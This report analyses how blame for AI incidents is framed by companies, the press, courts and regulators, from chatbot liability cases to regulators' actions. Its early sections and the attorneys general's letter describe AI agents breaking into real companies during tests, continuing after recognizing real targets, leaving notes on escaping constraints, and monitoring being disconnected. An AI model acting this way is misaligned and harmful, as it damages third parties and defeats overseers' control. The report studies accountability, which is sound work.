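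AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain this incident. That makes it harder to believe that misconfiguration fully explains the other incidents, although AISI, too, had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

### The testing company's account

In mid-August, Irregular published its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which focuses on the test in which a fictional company turned out to share its name with a real website. It attributes the overlap to "human oversight", which can mean either a human mistake or human supervision. CyberScoop repeated the phrase in its headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, where it seems to explain all the incidents instead of one badly chosen name.

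Irregular and Anthropic also emphasized different parts of the instructions. Irregular wrote that the instructions had included the addresses of the simulated target, and that the models targeted the real website "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic wrote that the prompts had not told Claude which systems were off limits. Both accounts can be true, but Irregular's makes the model look more at fault, and Anthropic's the people who wrote the prompts.

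Irregular nevertheless thought the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model's behavior, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about the models' skill but a weak one about their behavior, because a model that could break in might not do so. Anthropic later found large differences in behavior between models. In a simulated test based partly on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5.

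Security experts criticized Irregular's account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular counted several break-ins as one incident because they shared an underlying cause. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the account "full of excuses". Woodward also thought Irregular had given three incompatible reasons for the name overlap: a failed check, an obscure website and the possibility that new websites appear after a test is designed. The first two are compatible, since a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure website. His complaint that outsiders could not verify the account is stronger, because Irregular gave few dates and no total number of incidents.

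### "Mishap", "escaped" and "went rogue"

On July 31, journalists described the incidents in Anthropic's first post in very different ways. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) presented them as a management problem, while *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) presented them as a breakout. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) added that the models had acted "on their own", a phrase also used in *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own* (Moon, 2026).

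"Escaped" is misleading here. Anthropic had written that Claude reached the internet through an open path and did not deliberately try to escape. The word fits OpenAI's models much better. "On their own" is partly accurate. No person chose the real targets, but people had told the models to attack something. "Mishap", by contrast, makes the incidents sound like pure accidents, even though Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real company.

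Chan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, avoids most of these problems by stating only what the models did and when. In *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, Horne (2026) wrote that people make mistakes and that people have to make sure a test is sealed. A reader would probably think of negligence first.

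Some reports put more blame on the testing partner, Irregular, than Anthropic had. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, and SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* placed it on the partner's side. Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between the two companies and listed checks that both had failed to make. The reports' shorter account is easier to follow but leaves out Anthropic's share of the blame.

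At first, the word "rogue" appeared mainly in stories about OpenAI. Fatimah's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the idea to the company, and Chan did the same in the text of the Anthropic story. The word does not appear in OpenAI's July 21 post or in the Altman statement that Fatimah quoted. The programmer Simon Willison described the July 21 post as OpenAI's confession that its "agent harness" had carried out the attack, which makes the event sound more like a failure of the company's own software.

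Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked in its headline whether the disclosure was a "real worry or marketing". A company might gain from appearing to have built something dangerously capable. But Anthropic had stressed that Claude used basic techniques, which would be an odd way to advertise its skill. The suspicion is slightly more plausible for OpenAI, which described its models' abilities as state of the art. Still, neither company had much to gain from publishing a list of its own failures.

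Anthropic's harsher later judgments did not lead to uniformly harsher coverage. After the August post, TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue", while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* led with the return to testing and the new rules. After the September post, SecurityWeek emphasized Mythos 5's recklessness. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, led with the size of the search, although Anthropic had just called the models' behavior misaligned. These few articles suggest that the outlet can affect a reader's first impression as much as the company's wording does.

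### What four chosen cases can show

Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic each began by blaming a specific problem: an attack, a changed prompt, a bad update or an open connection. Later evidence drew attention to earlier decisions, such as how carefully the company had reviewed changes or monitored its tests. In its first account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI likewise wrote much more about what the models did than about the warnings that staff had missed. At Tumbler Ridge, the earlier decision was the main issue from the start.

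The companies' first explanations were mostly incomplete, but there is little evidence that they were invented. Users did attack Tay, and Claude's tests were misconfigured. Such explanations are hard to judge when they appear, because a true statement about the immediate cause can leave out the facts that matter most for negligence. In OpenAI's case, the Wall Street Journal revealed what the company had known before the shooting, whereas Anthropic itself published most of the evidence against its July account.

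These cases do not show that the companies' statements changed public opinion. Nobody polled the public before and after each statement, and YouGov's British poll about the break-ins asked only once who was responsible. The cases are also famous and unusually well documented, so they may not resemble the thousands of incidents that attract a single news story.

Even good polling might not show how an explanation affected blame, because companies often publish new explanations and new facts together. Suppose 50% of people had blamed Anthropic in late August and 60% had blamed it in mid-September (both figures are invented). The increase might have come from Anthropic's admission that Claude was misaligned, from the fourth incident, which it disclosed in the same post, or from unrelated news about AI. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers could describe the same break-in to two randomly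 chosen groups, give one group Anthropic's July explanation and the other its September one, and ask both how much they blame Claude, Anthropic and Irregular.

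## How courts answer the claim that the AI did it

People can blame an AI, but a court cannot order one to pay or to stop doing something, because a defendant has to be a legal person, which means that it can own property, make contracts and answer lawsuits. Companies have that status although they are not human, so lawmakers could in principle extend it to AI systems, but they have not. A judgment against a chatbot would be worth little anyway because a chatbot has no money. When a company tells a court "the AI did it", the victim therefore cannot sue the AI instead. If the argument succeeds and no other person or company is liable, the victim bears the loss.

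### Four routes from the machine to a company

Lawyers have four main ways to connect an AI's act to a company. The details vary between countries.

| Route | What the victim must prove | Does the company's intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, was careless, and so caused foreseeable harm | No |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused harm | No |
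| Liability like an employer's | Someone working for the company did wrong in the course of that work | No, though the worker's intent may |
| The company's own statement | The output counts as the company's, and is false or otherwise unlawful | Usually not, though some claims require carelessness |

To prove negligence in the pharmacy case, the mother would have to show that the chain skipped precautions a careful pharmacy would have taken, and that those precautions would have kept her out of the hospital. Much of the evidence would be in the chain's files.

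Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes. AI companies therefore have good reason to argue that software is not a product, or that the harm came from words, as it might with a book. Strict liability is less strict than it sounds, because courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was feasible, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

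An employer is liable for an employee's careless work even if it hired and supervised that employee well. If a pharmacist had given the bad advice, the mother would need to prove only that the pharmacist was careless. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a legal person and so cannot commit a legal wrong for which its owner would be liable. A court could instead ask whether the same advice would have been careless if a human had given it.

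The fourth route avoids this problem by treating the chatbot as a means of publishing, like a leaflet, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot acted on its own.

### What Air Canada argued

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within days. The airline refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

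According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Taken literally, this would also have excused it for bad advice from its human staff. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal, not the airline, worded the well-known claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

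Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He did not need a theory of machine agency. The rest was an ordinary claim of negligent misrepresentation, which does not require intent to mislead. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

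The airline lost on carelessness largely because it barely defended itself on that point. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. It pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the website, but could not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. It also relied on contract terms without supplying them. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a company that could document careful testing.

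The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. As a small claims decision, it does not bind other courts, but the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany has since reached a similar result. It held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading claims and rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website.

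### Google and the scam that no source mentioned

Air Canada knew its own fare rules. Google had a better argument than Air Canada because its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, draw on pages that other people wrote.

Two related Munich publishers sued after Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of their online shop. The AI Overview for that search answered yes, described the business as known for dubious practices, and associated it with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

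Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, so German law required it to act only after someone told it of an obvious violation. It pointed to genuine customer complaints about the publishers and said the links showed users where the summary came from. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they should not trust AI blindly.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court ruled that Google's AI overviews were Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had their own wording and structure, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also worried that victims would be left without a remedy, since they could not sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never published.

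The court did not accept that users' caution protected Google from liability. A newspaper can be liable for a false front-page headline even if readers could find the truth in the article inside, and the court applied the same reasoning to a summary that makes sense by itself. It added that the overviews would be much less useful than Google claimed if everyone had to check every link.

The publishers sought an injunction rather than damages, so neither intent nor carelessness mattered. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

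The ruling has limits. It is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers only had to show that their claims were credible, and the court rejected two of their requests. More importantly, the court left open whether Google would have had to check the text before anyone complained. The publishers had complained to Google on February 2, and a similar overview was still appearing eight days later. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation.

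Google disagreed with the ruling and told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). By mid-June it was set to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

An American court had been more receptive to the idea that users know AI can be wrong. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* compares the Munich case with one in which ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because it had warned users about errors and Riehl had not believed the claim. Both rulings could be right because the facts differ. Riehl was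 one skeptical reader, whereas Google showed its summary to people who were searching for the publishers.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In China, a provider won a lawsuit by arguing that an AI is not a person. A user named Liang noticed that a chatbot had given false information about a university campus. The chatbot generated replies that insisted the information was correct, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

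The court dismissed the claim. City News Service quotes the court's reasoning that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and so cannot make a binding offer. According to Cai, the court also classed the chatbot as a service, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault, not strictly liable as it could be for a product. The court found no fault because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken steps to reduce false output, and Liang had suffered no actual harm. The lawyers Song and Wang describe those steps as common in the industry. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed and the judgment is now final.

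The AI's lack of legal personality thus helped the company in the Hangzhou case, but it left Air Canada with nobody else to blame. Differences in the facts help explain the two results. Moffatt had spent money because of the chatbot's answer, while Liang had lost nothing. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own prices, a small set of facts that the airline could have checked. A general chatbot answers questions on any subject, so a court that required it never to be wrong would in effect ban it.

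A weakness of the Hangzhou test is that providers can meet their duty of care by doing what the rest of the industry does, even if the industry's standards are low. Gowling WLG summarizes the direction of Chinese courts as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic on accuracy. Common industry measures might still not be enough for the pharmacy chain, because wrong advice about medicines can do more harm than wrong information about a campus.

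### Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users

Lawsuits over suicides raise harder questions about cause than lawsuits over false information, because many things can contribute to a death.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the company had deliberately targeted minors and failed to take reasonable care for them, and that its app was a defective product. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she also alleged that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using the app.

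Character.AI replied that its software was not a product and that free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the negligence and product liability claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". That line may be hard to draw for a chatbot. The pharmacy's false sentence about a decongestant is an expression, but a lawyer could call the failure to block drug questions a design defect.

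Intent came up only in a separate claim that the companies had inflicted emotional distress deliberately or recklessly. Conway dismissed that claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). The mother could therefore pursue the company for negligence without showing anything like malice.

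At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order did not decide whether the app had caused the death. Character.AI said it had safety features to protect minors, and Google said it strongly disagreed with the decision. The law professor Eric Goldman, who was skeptical of the order for other reasons, warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins may give plaintiffs false hope, or else that such lawsuits may destroy the AI industry.

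No court will decide the matter in this case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and coached him toward suicide, and that OpenAI had neglected its duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. According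 to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company also said that he had consulted other sources and had misled ChatGPT by pretending his questions were about a fictional character.

The defense that Raine's death had other causes is serious, because American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, and a long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to show that Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. But a harm can have several causes, and a company can be liable for making an existing danger worse. People may even expect more care when a risk is known, as they would from a school counselor.

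The argument about misuse is weaker, because product law generally excuses a manufacturer only for misuse that it could not reasonably have foreseen. Pretending a question is for a story is one of the best-known ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI could answer that no safeguard stops every pretext, and that refusing to discuss suicide in fiction would fail many honest writers. The 100 referrals may show that the safeguards worked as well as anyone could expect, or that the system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation.

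No jury has weighed these arguments. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined Raine's case with other suits against OpenAI in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 suits and reported that they were on hold until a trial judge was assigned. The court does not appear to have set a trial date since. Other suits have proceeded separately. In April a federal judge refused to pause a case about ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five more complaints against OpenAI by private plaintiffs in one week in October.

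### Where judges and the public differ

Judges and ordinary people mostly agree that a company should be held responsible for its chatbot. YouGov's respondents were a little less likely to hold a company responsible for its chatbot than for its website. The tribunal in Moffatt's case treated the two the same, so it was slightly stricter than the public.

The larger disagreement is over whether to blame the AI itself. Participants in the bank hack experiment blamed the AI heavily, and a minority of the mock jurors found an AI partly at fault, but the courts assigned it no blame. In Moffatt's case and the Munich case, the courts also did not shift any responsibility to the user or the victim, whereas some mock jurors did once they could no longer blame the AI.

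Courts have also blamed users less than many of the people Banks interviewed did, but Moffatt had no reason to suspect anything was wrong. The suicide cases will be a better test, because OpenAI is asking a court to look closely at what the user did. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring says courts have not yet tested how juries will divide fault between AI companies and their users.

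The public and the courts may differ less on intent than they seem to. People assign more blame for deliberate harm, and courts can reflect that through separate claims or higher damages, but most of the claims here did not require proof of intent. A liability finding therefore does not mean that the judge thought the company meant harm, although a headline may give that impression.

### What settlements keep out of the record

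A dispute leads to a published ruling only if neither side gives in first. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon. If it had offered the $650 that the tribunal later awarded in damages, the dispute would probably have ended without a ruling or the famous argument about a chatbot's responsibility. Companies that pay promptly after a chatbot's mistake don't appear in the rulings, which may therefore overrepresent companies that fought weak cases.

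The public learns even less when the more serious cases settle. The parties to the Character.AI suits did not disclose their terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. A large payment could mean that the companies feared what a trial would reveal, or that they wanted to avoid publicity or a jury sympathetic to the plaintiffs. Without a trial, the public does not learn what the companies knew about the risk to teenagers, or whether a different design would have helped.

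The rulings also give little guidance on how a deployer and a developer should share the cost. Google was using its own AI, and the Air Canada decision does not mention who supplied the chatbot. If the pharmacy chain paid the mother and then recovered half from its AI supplier under a confidential contract, a court record would show at most the chain's liability.

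## How regulators and lawmakers frame incidents

Unlike courts, regulators can investigate an incident without waiting for a lawsuit. But they can act only under the laws they enforce, so they tend to explain an incident in terms those laws cover. Regulators enforcing different laws would ask different questions about the pharmacy case.

| Kind of law | Main question | Evidence in the pharmacy case |
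|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Did the company mislead its customers or treat them unfairly? | Advertisements that called the chatbot reliable |
| Privacy | Did it use personal data lawfully? | What it stored about the mother's blood pressure |
| Online safety | Did it assess and reduce the risks that the law names? | The chain's risk assessment, if the law covers its chatbot |
| Product liability and safety | Was the product less safe than people are entitled to expect? | How often the chatbot was wrong about drug interactions |

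The answers could easily differ. A chain that had never advertised its chatbot as reliable would be less likely to face action from a consumer agency, even if the mother was just as ill. A chain could also break privacy law even if its chatbot gave perfect advice.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company did not mean to. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

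In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

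The FTC judges deception by comparing what a company promised with what it did. The company's advertisements would therefore matter after its AI agent broke into another company's computers, even though they would reveal little about why the agent did it. Safety claims can become evidence against the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend making fewer of them. Saying nothing would not fully protect the company, because a practice can be unfair without any false statement.

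Consumer law does not easily cover the break-ins of summer 2026. Hugging Face, a victim of OpenAI's agents, was not a customer who had believed an advertisement. The FTC could argue that the companies misled their customers about how well they controlled their models, but it would then have to show that this mattered to people paying for a chatbot.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could result in significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The company had also warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm this. The evidence of disproportionate scrutiny is thin, since the FTC said that people at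 other AI companies had also received demands, without naming them. Anthropic's statements are not admissions, because a company about to sell shares has to warn investors about anything that might go badly wrong.

### What Florida says OpenAI knew

State attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer laws, have gone further than the FTC. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida is seeking civil penalties and a court order that would, among other changes, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Florida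 Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) devotes a section to OpenAI's marketing. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also cites social media posts that present ChatGPT as a help with healthcare, and objects that the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. It then describes the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager. According to his parents' lawsuit, he died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

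Nelson's death raises much the same questions as the pharmacy case, except that Florida can also use the marketing to argue that OpenAI encouraged people to trust ChatGPT on the subject where it failed. OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT warns users that it can make mistakes. A similar argument helped the company in Mark Walters's defamation case, but the reader in that case had not believed the false claim.

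Florida's description of what OpenAI knew varies from page to page. The state accuses the company of a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT, but also of pursuing money "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". It calls the chatbot's friendly manner toward teenagers reckless at best and willful at worst. Recklessness, which means ignoring a known risk, lies between negligence and malice. Because Florida alleges all of these, it does not have to decide before trial which one it can prove.

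Florida sometimes treats publicity as evidence of what OpenAI knew. Federal privacy rules require parental consent when a company has actual knowledge that children under 13 are using its service. Florida argues that OpenAI must know this because of "widespread reporting". That inference is reasonable for children in general, but weaker for any particular child's account.

Florida also writes about ChatGPT as if it were a criminal, saying that it "proactively aids, abets, and promotes dangerous activities". Elsewhere, it criticizes OpenAI for making ChatGPT seem like a person. Florida's argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act with little guidance partly reconciles the two. Florida uses ChatGPT's independence to make OpenAI look worse, though a company might cite an AI's independence to excuse itself.

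Florida's complaint presents one side's case, and much of its evidence comes from news reports, published studies and private lawsuits. It contains at least one error, saying that the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed nine people, which seems to count the attacker among the dead. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced that prosecutors have separately opened a criminal investigation after reviewing ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. Intent or knowledge would probably matter more in a criminal case than under consumer law.

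### From the Hugging Face breach to eight more lawsuits

On August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they accuse OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls. They call the breach the company's "misconduct" and treat the agents as something OpenAI failed to control, without suggesting that the agents share the blame.

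The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and that employees struggled to keep up with the test data. OpenAI's account, published about three weeks later, supported much of this.

The letter is less convincing on the law. The attorneys general say only that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and privacy statutes, and they do not identify a consumer whom the breach misled. The word "unleashed" also suggests that OpenAI released the model on purpose, but the agents had escaped from a test. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run them safely.

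Six of those 15 states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) sued OpenAI on October 14, along with Arizona and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also say that these risks and the risk of rogue agents were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho blamed the harm on OpenAI's "reckless behavior and ChatGPT's uniquely dangerous features and content".

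The claim about testing connects the break-ins to consumer law better than the August letter did. If OpenAI told parents that it tested its models carefully, tests that went badly wrong are evidence that the statement was false, even though no parent was a victim of the break-ins.

The states sued separately because each attorney general gets this power from state law. Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's Brenna Bird said her state's law lets her act for all Iowans who have been hurt, while Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted a Nebraska jury to judge the harm to Nebraska. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where most of more than 150 bills had not had a committee vote. Bird also quoted a recent interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's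 benefits. Such a remark makes a failure look like a risk the company chose to take, though it proves little about any particular incident.

### How OpenAI replied

OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". On the rogue agents, Fortune reported that OpenAI was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

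OpenAI also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or practical tasks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures do not refute the most serious allegations, which concern a small number of vulnerable users. If 999 teenagers used a chatbot for 10 minutes a day and one for five hours, the average would still be just over 10 minutes.

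Some of the states' public statements are exaggerated too. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) quotes West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, as saying there were "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help, so a better criticism may be that the guardrails did not work.

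All of the alleged harms may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Even if the current version is safer, OpenAI could still owe penalties if its earlier advertising was deceptive. The improvement would matter more in deciding whether a court should order further changes.

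### Two British investigations of Grok

British regulators have focused more on companies' legal duties than on their promises. In January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to create sexualized images of women and children, the online safety regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X. It asked whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to assess the risk of illegal content, take appropriate steps to keep British users from seeing it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom does not need to prove that anyone at X wanted such images, or to explain why Grok produced them.

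In February the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, began to investigate whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok. It treated the images as a possible misuse of personal data, while the other regulator considered whether the platform might have failed to control illegal content.

Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. Such an image would harm the woman in it in the same way wherever somebody made it. Anyone who assigned blame based only on Ofcom's investigation would blame X for its platform and might overlook the developer's role.

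X responded within days of Ofcom's announcement, before any ruling, saying it had restricted Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. The authority had blocked Replika two years earlier, partly because of the risk to children. It found that Luka lacked a legal basis for using personal data and had no effective age checks, so the fine does not establish that the chatbot injured anyone.

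### Laws that settle part of the blame in advance

California, Colorado and the European Union have passed laws that partly determine who is to blame for an AI incident before it happens. A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would do the same.

| Law | Status | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Causation, foreseeability and the fault of others |
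| Colorado's 2026 law | Passed | Developers and deployers share fault in certain discrimination cases | How much fault each one had |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | Software is a product, and its maker can be liable without being careless | Whether it was defective and caused the harm |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Whether Congress will pass it, and in what form |

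AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. If the pharmacy case happened in California, neither the chain nor its supplier could defend itself by arguing that the chatbot had acted on its own. They could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer, or that the mother should have read the leaflet. The law rules out only the most direct form of the machine agency defense, and a good lawyer would probably have argued foreseeability even without the law.

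It also does not address how jurors should handle the blame they would have given the AI. Some of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study moved that blame to the victim or the user.

Court rulings on chatbots mostly leave open how to divide blame between developer and deployer. Colorado's law divides it in proportion to each one's fault, according to Nguyen and colleagues. If the developer of a hiring tool was twice as much at fault as the employer that used it, the developer would bear two-thirds of the blame and the employer one-third. But the rule covers only claims under the state's antidiscrimination law in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision, such as whom to hire, so it would not help the mother in the pharmacy case.

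The EU directive would help her more if she lived in Europe and the chatbot came on the market after the new rules took effect. She would not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so she might be able to claim against the chain as well as the developer. The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which makes it harder for a company to excuse harm by saying the product learned the behavior, as in Matthias's elevator example.

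Someone harmed by advice from a pharmacy chain's chatbot might still lose a claim under the EU's new product liability directive, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish. The pharmacy chain could compare its chatbot's answer to that advice. The claimant's lawyers could reply that a chatbot is software, and that software which keeps producing dangerous answers is defective.

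The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on misalignment. The draft, which has one Republican backer, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Hugging Face is the obvious example of such a third party. A developer gains nothing under AB 316 by saying that its AI acted on its own, and that claim could help the victim's case under the SAFE AI Act. Developers might then prefer to say that a user ordered the harmful act.

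### The case for a statutory duty of care

None of these laws specifies the precautions an AI company must take. A statutory duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and regulators could enforce it before anyone was hurt. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for one in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which proposes that Congress require chatbot companies to protect minors, test their products for risks to minors and publish the results.

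The group points out that no federal law specifically requires such tests. Companies have made voluntary commitments, but they can drop them, and according to the group, they have kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. The group also mentions Character.AI's bankruptcy. A lawsuit after a death may recover little if the company has no money left, whereas a duty to test applies while the company is still in business.

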